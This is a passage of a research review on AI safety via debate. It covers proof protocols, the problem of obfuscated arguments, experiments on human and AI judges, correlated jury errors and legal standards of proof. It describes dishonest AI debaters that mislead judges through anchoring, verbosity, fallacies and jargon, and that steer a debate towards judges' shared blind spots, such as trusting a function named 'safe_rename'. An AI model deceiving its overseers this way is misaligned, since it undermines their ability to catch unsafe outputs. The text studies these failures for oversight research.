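Researchers have since looked for protocols in which an honest debater can beat an obfuscated argument. Each protocol specifies who must state what, who may challenge it, and what the judge then checks.

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem in 2018 that covers the problems in PSPACE and depends on which debater has a winning strategy. The first debater has one if it can choose an opening move, and then a response to each of the opponent's replies, so that the judge ends up convinced whatever the opponent does.

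The halving procedure from the prime-counting example can also settle what a very long computer simulation will produce, with the judge checking a single step at the end. But the opponent has to know which half is wrong each time. Irving and colleagues assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so the opponent would always know. They presented the theorem only as an analogy and didn't expect trained systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The procedure can fail on an obfuscated argument, in which a debater with limited computing power can't tell which half is wrong.

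Cross-examination also helps in theory, under the same unrealistic assumption. If the state of the simulation is too large for the judge to read, a debater can describe it ambiguously. The opponent can force the debater to commit to one version by questioning separate copies of it about individual details. Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

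### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the debater write out its whole argument, so that the opponent can check every line. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol based on this idea. It is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with limited effort.

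If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the procedure is simple. One debater writes out the argument, the opponent points to a step, and the judge checks that step using only the earlier lines it depends on. If the step is right, the first debater wins.

But people often disagree, so a second version works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The model has to collect studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The debate goes like this:

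1. At each step, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes. It might put the probability that people would see a clear flaw in a certain study at 75%.
2. The debaters draw an answer at random with this probability. Each contributes a random number without seeing the other's, so neither can fix the result.
3. The argument continues from the answer they drew.
4. The opponent may stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability.
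5. The judge then puts only that question to a sample of people. If the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, the first debater wins. Otherwise the opponent wins.
6. If the opponent never makes a challenge, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

If the claim is true, a first debater who follows the rules wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. If it's false, an opponent who follows the rules holds the first debater to at most 40%. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The honest side needs only somewhat more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and it can still win if the other side has unlimited computing power.

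This guarantee depends on a stability condition, which is that errors of at most *δ* in the stated probabilities can change the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times *δ*. The guarantee is useful only if *K* is small. If the final question is what share of a thousand people would say yes, an error of one percentage point in each person's probability changes the average by at most one point, so *K* is 1. If the question is whether the number of people saying yes is odd or even, a single changed answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that such a result would mean little anyway when people's answers are uncertain.

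The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of *K*, but not with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published proof, checking one challenged step would require about 20 million answers even when *K* = 1, because the judge has to detect a discrepancy of about a sixth of a percentage point. A developer would have to use a much looser check, which the published proof wouldn't cover.

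The other drawback is that the debater has to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to documenting every piece of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a version of the argument that people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own reasoning is short.

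### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking a claim into subclaims, but gives the two sides different jobs. The prover proposes the subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate a mistake, the estimator wins.

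In the earlier protocols, the side attacking an argument lost if it couldn't find the flaw. Here the prover bears that risk. The estimator can rate every step of the 1,000-step argument about renaming 99.9% likely and still maintain that the conclusion is false, since one wrong step is enough to defeat the argument. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where its own mistake is can't identify an estimate that is clearly wrong.

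An honest prover with a sound 1,000-step argument has a similar problem. Each step is true, so every estimate is too low, but only by 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to win on. The protocol therefore requires another kind of stability, in which small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims do not have a large effect on whether the main claim is true. To meet this requirement, the defender of the storage program might offer many overlapping tests instead of one long chain of reasoning, so that the conclusion would survive doubts about any single test.

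The proof has two parts:

- An honest prover who has a stable way to break down a true claim, and who can solve the resulting subproblems, can always win.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover, even if the argument is unstable or obfuscated.

The protocol therefore sometimes rejects a true claim because the prover can't find a stable argument for it. For the storage program, this would delay a safe release, which is usually better than approving an unsafe one.

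"On average" means averaged over a distribution of questions. A trained prover should be honest on almost all of them, but the theorem allows it to deceive the judge on a few. Developers may not know which ones, and that could matter a great deal if the question about renaming is among them.

The result also relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. Here the prover commits first, and for each strategy it might choose, the proof constructs an estimator that can beat it. If the prover changes its strategy, the estimator may have to change too, so real training, in which both keep changing, may not reach this equilibrium.

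An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the proof didn't work. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. The error didn't invalidate the protocol, but it is some reason for caution about theoretical guarantees that few people have checked.

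### Penalising arguments that depend on too little

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that handles the same class of problems with stronger guarantees. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her opponent, Bob, shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, according to a formula, and the debate continues on that one. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the last small question.

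Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and she names 66 that do. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Without knowing anything about the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a false one.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, a single false claim makes her wrong, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of picking the false one. He can have her argument rejected because it is too delicate.

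Li and colleagues measure this with a number *ρ*, called fractional block sensitivity. Each subclaim gets a weight, and any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that all the subclaims can have under this rule is *ρ*. Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, so if Alice's conclusion is false, his chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/*ρ*. *ρ* is about 3.9 for Alice's 66 papers, 50 for her 50 papers, and 1,000 for an argument of 1,000 steps that all have to be true.

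Over *d* rounds, Bob's chance of reaching a false final claim is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this is one in 64, so a single debate would usually miss the lie. But 293 debates would have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. Checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 final claims if each claim had 99 subclaims.

This guarantee is worst-case, meaning it applies to each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for the side that is right, meaning it works whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier than it would be for a Stackelberg equilibrium, though they haven't tested it with AI systems.

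| | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the side making the claim provides | The whole argument | Subclaims, one level at a time | Subclaims and their truth values, one level at a time |
| What the opponent does | Challenges one step | Estimates probabilities | Rejects a delicate argument or picks a subclaim at random |
| Main limitation | The full argument must be short enough to write | The claim needs a stable breakdown | The claim needs a stable breakdown |
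| Equilibrium | Dominant strategies | Stackelberg | Dominant strategies |
| Guarantee | Worst-case | Average-case against a dishonest prover | Worst-case |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same breakdown if it can only ask for human judgements and can't examine how people reach them. To be right 90% of the time when *ρ* is 4 and there are three levels, the judge and an honest opponent must together look up at least 52 answers. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because this limit applies to every question, not only the hardest ones.

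### Whether stable arguments need an opponent

In this protocol, Bob calculates how delicate the argument is and then makes a weighted random choice. Unlike a lawyer, he doesn't need to find the flaw or even understand the subject, so it is reasonable to ask whether the protocol needs a second AI system with the opposite goal.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that in some settings a judge can check a single system's work without a debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate requires two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that developers may have neither an evenly matched pair nor a truthful system. In their alternative, one system tries to convince the judge that it carried out a computation correctly. The computation must be robust, meaning that changing a small fraction of the human answers it used would not change its result. The judge can then check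 a sample of those answers.

A dishonest system might invent a new record of its work after learning which answers the judge wants to see. The protocol therefore requires it to first send checksums, short numerical summaries that limit its ability to change the record later. This is similar to making both sides file their evidence before a hearing.

Developers can often create robustness in practice by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. But Chen and colleagues' protocol needs a precise description of the whole computation at the start. Li and colleagues' protocol lets Alice decide how to break down each claim as the debate proceeds, which suits open-ended questions better. An opponent also remains useful when it knows where the flaw is, since it can go straight there instead of relying on hundreds of random checks.

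### When the judge gets the last question wrong

All of these protocols reduce a large dispute to one or more small questions for a human judge. The proofs define correctness by the human answers. They allow for disagreement between people, and robustness allows for a limited fraction of changed answers, but none of the theorems covers a judge who makes systematic errors on those questions.

Even random errors by the judge can make an honest debater look dishonest. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an honest Alice should never lose, so a developer running 293 debates could treat one loss as proof that she is wrong. But if the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice will lose at least once about 95% of the time. The developer could instead count losses, since an honest Alice would lose about three of the 293 debates and a dishonest one at least seven on average.

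Counting losses wouldn't correct a systematic error. Suppose the engineer believes that any function called "safe_rename" is safe. A dishonest defender could break down its case so that every false claim at the bottom concerns a function with such a name. Even if the critic picked a false claim every time, the engineer would still approve it, so more debates would only add to the defender's wins.

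In 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed as an open problem how to handle judges who answer some questions incorrectly. They asked whether a protocol could tolerate a limited number of errors, or errors on randomly selected questions. The engineer's errors all concern one kind of question that the defender can choose to raise, so they fit neither case.

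## Judges, juries and their errors

Even a well-run debate ends with a question that someone must answer, and an engineer who trusts the name "safe_rename" may answer it wrongly. The protocol therefore depends on its judge's abilities and typical errors. With several judges, it also depends on whether they tend to make the same errors.

### What a judge has to be able to do

Judges can rely on a critic to find the flaw in an argument, but they must be able to recognise it when the critic points it out. Elasky and colleagues found that debate was useful only when the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's objections.

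To measure checking, the researchers reviewed exchanges that had ended in a correct verdict and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Did debate help? | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
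| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | No | 67% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic. It was like an engineer who reads that an odd file name returns somebody else's document, sees that the defender disagrees, and rules without uploading the file to test the claim.

Where debate helped, the judge ended up about as good as the critic at recognising right and wrong answers. These critics were free to agree with the answer, and nobody had trained them to win. A developer who does train the critic to win still has reason to use a judge. DeepMind's critic was trained this way and ended up objecting to almost everything, so its opinion alone would have been nearly worthless.

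Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct answers about as often as before. This kind of improvement is more useful in training, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap on programming problems.

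Rebuttals also added very little. In the pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with or without them, so nearly all the benefit came from one good critique. Rebuttals may matter more when debaters are trained to win. When DeepMind's critic bluffed a weak judge, the solver's reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

These conditions are still only a promising hypothesis, because the experiment covered just five pairs of models. The two pairs that didn't benefit met neither condition, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. A developer who has some questions with known answers could test both conditions before relying on a judge.

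### Whether the judge should ask questions

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found that letting an AI judge ask questions can make the judge much easier to mislead, even though asking seems like an obvious way to clarify an argument.

One experiment measured how strongly each protocol rewards honesty. An AI system argued for the right answer to a question in one run and for the wrong answer in another, and the experiment compared its rewards, which depended on the judge's final beliefs. A score of 0 means that the system gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth. A score of 2 means that the judge completely believes the right answer when the system defends it and completely rejects the wrong answer when the system defends that instead. The questions were 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini was the judge,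 and stronger models argued, some of them with a calculator.

| What the judge did | Reward for honesty |
|---|---|
| Decided alone | 1.24 |
| Read one side's argument | 1.23 |
| Heard one side and questioned it (consultancy) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Read a debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

In the first row, the system earned a larger reward if its answer matched what the judge already believed. The judge therefore did better alone than when questioning a consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that the interaction itself made the judge vulnerable.

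That may be right, but part of the drop may also come from the consultants' different instructions. The researchers told them that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The systems that wrote a single argument were told to argue as well as they could for their assigned answer, which is a somewhat milder request.

The result also comes from one small model questioning an adviser with no opponent. In a debate, the opponent can point out an evasive answer. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues let a judge ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy.

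A judge's questions may be less useful than an opponent's. The engineer doesn't know which question would expose the missing check, whereas the critic has read the program. The defender can also learn from a question what worries the engineer, and then address the worry instead of the program. If the engineer is unsure about something, it may be safer to tell both sides and let the critic ask the questions.

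Nobody seems to know how well people can judge a model's answers by questioning it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes a research agenda on systematic human error in training AI. *Cognitive Science*, as the agenda is titled, lists as open questions whether people judge a model's answers better when they can question it, and which questions work best.

### Four ways to mislead a reader

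*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an experiment at Brown University, is the most direct test of whether debaters can exploit human judges. It used short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and a human judge who hadn't read the story had to decide which debater was right.

Each debate had six turns. Both sides described the case, then made their accusations, then replied to each other. The researchers first generated an ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways and left the other side's text alone:

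- **Anchoring** moved information that the debater had already introduced to a more prominent place, so that it would colour what came later.
- **Verbosity** made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.
- **Fallacies** added faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's case.
- **Jargon** replaced plain wording with technical or legalistic language that added nothing.

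They did this for both the truthful side and the other side, with two versions each time. Each story therefore had 16 rewritten debates and one ordinary one, for a total of 68.

The researchers recruited 400 people and kept 369 after excluding those who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), compared with an ordinary debate. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when its own text had been rewritten and 50% when its opponent's had. The 8.6-point shift is about half of that 17-point difference.

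No single technique had a statistically significant effect:

| Technique | Estimated shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |

Only about 80 people saw each technique, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. They are all in the same direction, and the data provide no evidence that one technique works better than another. The verbosity result is also harder to interpret because the longer version contained an extra reason, which readers could legitimately have found persuasive.

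Before the experiment that produced the 8.6-point figure, the researchers had six AI models judge every rewritten debate. They kept a debate only if the rewriting moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and moved none away, and they regenerated the rest. This selection probably makes the figure higher than it would be for an unselected set of debates. Some selection is realistic, because a debater in training also keeps whatever works, but it would select on its own judge and from far more attempts.

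The experiment also let only one side use these techniques. If training taught both debaters to use them, some of the effect might cancel out, but the judge would still have to work out which of two manipulative arguments was true. Because the researchers told the models to use the techniques, the results don't show how often debaters would learn them.

After giving their verdicts, participants answered questions about bias. Only 30% (88 people) correctly identified the rewritten side, and 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or having just ruled against a debater may have made them more inclined to call that debater biased.

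### Which side speaks first

Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the rewriting, and it required no manipulation.

Speaking order may not fully explain the gap between 63% and 41%, however. The same side spoke first in every version of a story. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 63% comes from one pair of stories and the 41% from the other. The figures might look the same if the second pair were harder mysteries. Speaking order does fit the data well, since the first speaker won at similar rates in both pairs (63% and 59%), but with four stories this could easily be a coincidence.

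The direction of the effect may also vary between judges. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI judges favoured the second speaker. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often AI judges comparing two answers changed their verdict when the answers were swapped. This happened 32% of the time for a small model and 12% to 15% for stronger ones.

Developers can check whether the order of the arguments affects an AI judge's verdict fairly easily, by running the judge on both orders and accepting the verdict only if the two agree. A person can't read the same debate afresh in the other order, so different people have to read different versions. If the debaters write their openings at the same time, neither can answer the other's, but the judge still has to read one of them first.

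### Checklists, directions and other guidance

Training and experience don't seem to make people immune to biases in judgment. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which jurors and professional judges decided short written cases. Both groups were prone to anchoring, to being swayed by a case's wording, and to thinking an outcome had been predictable once they knew it. They also tended to neglect base rates (how common something is in general). The review cites work by Guthrie and colleagues for several of these findings.

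Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich proposed remedies in *Blinking on the Bench* (2007). According to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, these include checklists and procedures that make judges consider several factors in turn, and such measures have reduced the variation between judges. The Brown researchers suggest a similar procedure for debate. Before giving a verdict, the judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how each side answered the other's objections.

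Using a checklist to make engineers' judgments more consistent is sensible, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. If the checklist leads every engineer to consider whether a function's name suggests that it is safe, they will agree more often and still be wrong. A better checklist would have them identify which claims they have personally tested and which objections the defender never answered.

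Courts also give jurors directions on how to weigh particular kinds of evidence. The Brown researchers cite a 2021 article by Rebecca Helm on directions that draw on research, for example about false memories, and they found a hint that similar directions could help in debates. Participants who explained their verdicts with physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity.

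However, nobody had told the judges to focus on physical evidence. Careful readers may have been more likely to mention it, or it may have solved these particular mysteries. Debaters can also exploit directions given to judges. If a judge is told to favour physical evidence, a trained debater will learn to describe everything as physical evidence.

Instructions to AI judges can greatly affect their accuracy. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether sixteen small language models could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when given the reference answer. Telling one of the weaker judges to be lenient lowered its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, while a stronger model's accuracy barely changed. When another model reasoned at length, telling it to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, apparently because its reasoning cast doubt on correct solutions.

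Long reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge. Of the thirteen models that Laddha and colleagues tested both ways, eight judged mathematics better with an immediate one-word verdict than with long reasoning, while eight did better with long reasoning on questions of common sense and general knowledge. Debate judges have a harder task because, unlike these models, they have no reference answer, so a developer would have to compare the two methods again for debate.

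### How voting can magnify an error

Besides giving better instructions, courts often use several jurors, in the hope that one person's mistake won't decide the case. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a theoretical case for doing the same in AI debate. It shows that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that a diverse jury may reduce this risk.

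Suppose five people judge a debate independently, and each has probability *p* of being right. A majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

If *p* is 53.6%, the majority is right about 57% of the time. Voting has helped a little.

Now suppose the dishonest side writes more persuasively, and this moves every judge 8.6 points towards it, the average shift in the Brown experiment. Each judge's chance of being right falls to 45%. The panel's chance falls by 16 points, to about 41%, which is almost twice the drop for each judge.

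The judges in this example still vote independently, but they all lean the same way, so majority voting magnifies their error, and a larger panel magnifies it further. With 101 judges, the majority would be right about 77% of the time before the shift and 16% after it. This follows from a result dating back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. As a panel grows, its verdict becomes almost certainly right if each member is right more than half the time, and almost certainly wrong if each is right less than half the time.

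Bias harms a panel's accuracy much less if its members are biased in different directions. Suppose speaking order alone explained the 63% and 41% figures. A panel of 101 people who all read the truthful side second would be right only about 3% of the time. If half of them read the debate in the other order, the panel would be right about 67% of the time. The panel improves because its members' preferences for the first speaker largely cancel, even though no individual judges better.

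### Judges who make the same mistakes

Judges can also fail together on particular questions without leaning the same way in general. Let *K* be the number of judges, *ε* the probability that each one errs, and *ρ* the average correlation between two judges' errors. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. Laddha and colleagues use the formula

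*ε*(1 − *ε*)/*K* × [1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*].

This is the variance, from one question to the next, of the share of judges who err. It is related to the probability that the majority is wrong, but isn't the same. If 30% of a panel errs on average, the majority is wrong only when the share exceeds half. With many independent judges, the share stays close to 30%, so this rarely happens. When *ρ* is 1, the share is always either 0 or 100%, so the majority is wrong as often as any single judge.

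The formula also shows how many independent judges a panel is worth, in the sense of having the same variance. The answer is *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*). For five judges who are each right 70% of the time:

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 71% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

The last column can't be calculated from the formula alone. It also assumes that each question has its own level of difficulty, which is the same for all the judges, and that their errors are otherwise independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses the same statistical model and reports that it works well. For panels of copies of one AI model, predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 or 9 points. Allowing for correlation reduced the typical error to less than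 one point.

The correlations in those panels ranged from about 0.66 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.7, even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did worse than independent judges would, at least when every model had the same instructions.

Other experiments with panels of AI judges have had similarly modest results. Laddha and colleagues tried all ten possible panels of three from their five best judges. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time at a third of the cost. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel did significantly better than its best member on any set of questions. On 82 of 83 questions that a judging system called Jev had confidently got wrong, the middle verdict of three language models was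 the same wrong answer.

This is a serious problem for the software company if it hopes to replace its engineer with five copies of a model. If one copy believes that "safe_rename" is safe because of its name, the others almost certainly do too.

### Panels of people

Human panels have done better so far. In a 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement on one of ten topics, such as quantum computers or laboratory-grown embryo models, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After reading an exchange, most answered the same question again, while one group answered a related question on the same topic.

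About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, for instance, but someone who thinks nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that it only funded research on them in that decade. The researchers measured people's beliefs before each debate so they could see whether it corrected those who were mistaken or misled those who were right.

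Some participants also discussed the question in small groups, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. The researchers later calculated how groups would have done if they had voted instead of talking:

| Who decided | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no group | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Individuals in discussion groups, before discussing | 52.0% | 63.0% |
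| A majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In a weighted vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence. If two people choose one answer with confidence 40 each and a third chooses the other with confidence 90, the third person's answer wins by 90 to 80.

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is the largest improvement in the study, but most of it came from the debate. Across the two conditions used for the votes, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. A majority vote added about one point, and weighting the votes by confidence added roughly three more. The votes are a reanalysis of answers that people gave for other purposes, so a new experiment could well find a different figure.

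Weighting votes by confidence helped because people who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Those with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. AISI suggests weighting human judgements this way when training AI systems on them, but a debater could learn to make people overconfident. In the same study, consultancy increased people's confidence without making them more accurate, and a weighted vote would give extra influence to anyone consultancy had misled.

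Discussion didn't help. People in the discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time before talking to each other and 62.2% afterwards. When people discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

### Why a lone dissenter gives way

AI judges gained little from working in panels. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven models and instructed some members to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. They made each majority as narrow as possible, two against one or four against three. Each panel read a debate and then voted or deliberated.

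A vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% afterward, or 55.3% with weighted voting. Neither gain was statistically significant, and panels of seven did no better. Forcing the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that had started with a correct majority sometimes abandoned it.

The researchers then looked at judges who found themselves in the minority after the debate. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed theirs. This looks like conformity, which does no harm if the majority is usually right. But whether a minority judge gave way also depended on whether it was right and on who else was on the panel:

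| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of copies, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to be corrected, even though judges who were right tended to be more confident. In mixed panels, correction was the more likely of the two. Deliberation raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies. The difference between mixed panels and panels of copies was clear with seven judges, but could be due to chance with three.

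Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones among identical judges, which would weaken the idea that lies are hard to defend. They also mention a simpler possibility, that some models may stick more rigidly than others to the researchers' instruction to hold a false belief. After reading a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% to 8% correct, while Gemini 2.5 Pro judges rose from 4% to 20%. A mixed panel contains some more flexible judges like Gemini's, so its mistaken members may be easier to correct whether or not diversity itself helps.

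The researchers also gave the members of the mixed panels different personal backgrounds to act out, so the improvement could come from the mix of models, the backgrounds, or both. They never tested voting with a mixed panel, which is perhaps the result a developer would most want to know, given that voting beat discussion among copies.

Deliberation may be a poor way to reach simple verdicts. Laddha and colleagues had three AI judges criticise each other's verdicts for up to five rounds. No panel was as accurate as its strongest member alone. The researchers think that a bare verdict of right or wrong gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that was correct can adopt another's confident mistake.

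All of these panels faced debaters that hadn't trained against them. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues think the crucial test is the worst case, in which a dishonest debater can steer towards whichever claims the judges get wrong. A jury makes this harder because the debater has to find a claim that misleads most of the members. If the company's panel has an engineer, a security specialist and two different AI models, the name "safe_rename" may fool only one of them. But a debater that trains against the same panel for long enough will learn which mistakes the majority shares, and the votes won't reveal those mistakes because the judges agree on those questions.

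## Standards of proof, appeals and supervision of the judge

When every member of a panel makes the same mistake, adding votes won't correct it. Judges and jurors in court make mistakes too, so courts decide in advance which kind of mistake they would rather risk, and they let other people review what the judge did.

### Which error to risk

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the judge remains unconvinced. The standard of proof determines how confident the judge must be before ruling for the side with the burden. US courts describe their standards in words, but some scholars translate them into probabilities. *Legal Probabilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives typical figures. An ordinary civil claim needs a "preponderance of the evidence" (more than 50%), some especially weighty civil cases need "clear and convincing evidence" (around 75% to 80%), and a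 criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt (perhaps 95%). The same evidence can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, but a victim's family later won a civil case against him.

In *Addington v. Texas*, Burger (1979) explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. Under the preponderance standard, he and the state would have shared the risk of a mistake about equally, which the Supreme Court thought unfair because he could lose his liberty. It chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, over proof beyond a reasonable doubt because psychiatrists can seldom be that certain and because doctors and relatives would have continuing opportunities to get a mistaken commitment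 corrected.

The right threshold can be worked out from the costs of the two errors. Suppose the defender has to show that the file-storage program is safe, and the engineer thinks it is safe with probability *p*. Let *A* be the cost of wrongful acceptance, meaning how much worse it is to release an unsafe program than to block it. Let *R* be the cost of wrongful rejection, meaning how much worse it is to block a safe program than to release it. Releasing the program then has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and blocking it has an average cost of *pR*. Releasing is better when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pR*, which is the same as

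*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongful acceptance is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.8. An engineer who is 75% confident that a program is safe should then block it, because releasing it has an expected harm of 0.25 × 4 = 1, while blocking it has an expected harm of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

In *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, Günther (2026) derives the same threshold for criminal trials and argues that it should rise with the severity of the punishment. If wrongly convicting someone of murder is ten times as bad as wrongly acquitting them, the judge needs to be about 91% confident of guilt to convict.

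A threshold of 0.8 doesn't guarantee four wrongful rejections for every wrongful acceptance. If the engineer reviews 100 programs and is rightly 95% confident that each is safe, they accept all of them, including about five that are unsafe, and make no wrongful rejections. If they are rightly 75% confident in each, they reject all of them, including about 75 that are safe, and make no wrongful acceptances.

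Some legal scholars reject probability thresholds altogether. One objection is that a threshold can be met without scrutinizing the evidence in the individual case. If 90% of a supplier's programs are safe, the engineer could be 90% confident that this one is safe without knowing anything else about it. A protocol could address this by also requiring the defender to answer every specific objection from the critic.

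The threshold also depends on what happens after the verdict. Once the program has leaked a real customer's file, nobody can undo the leak. If the company first releases the program to a hundred test accounts that contain no real files, a mistake does much less harm, and a lower standard may be enough. *Addington* relied on similar reasoning about correcting mistakes later.

### Letting the judge abstain

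A judge that isn't sure could also refer the case to a reviewer with more time. Suppose referral carries a loss of 0.4, compared with 1 for a wrongful rejection and 4 for a wrongful acceptance, and suppose the reviewer is always right.

| Engineer's confidence that the program is safe | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of blocking | Cost of referring | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Block |
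| 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 | Refer |
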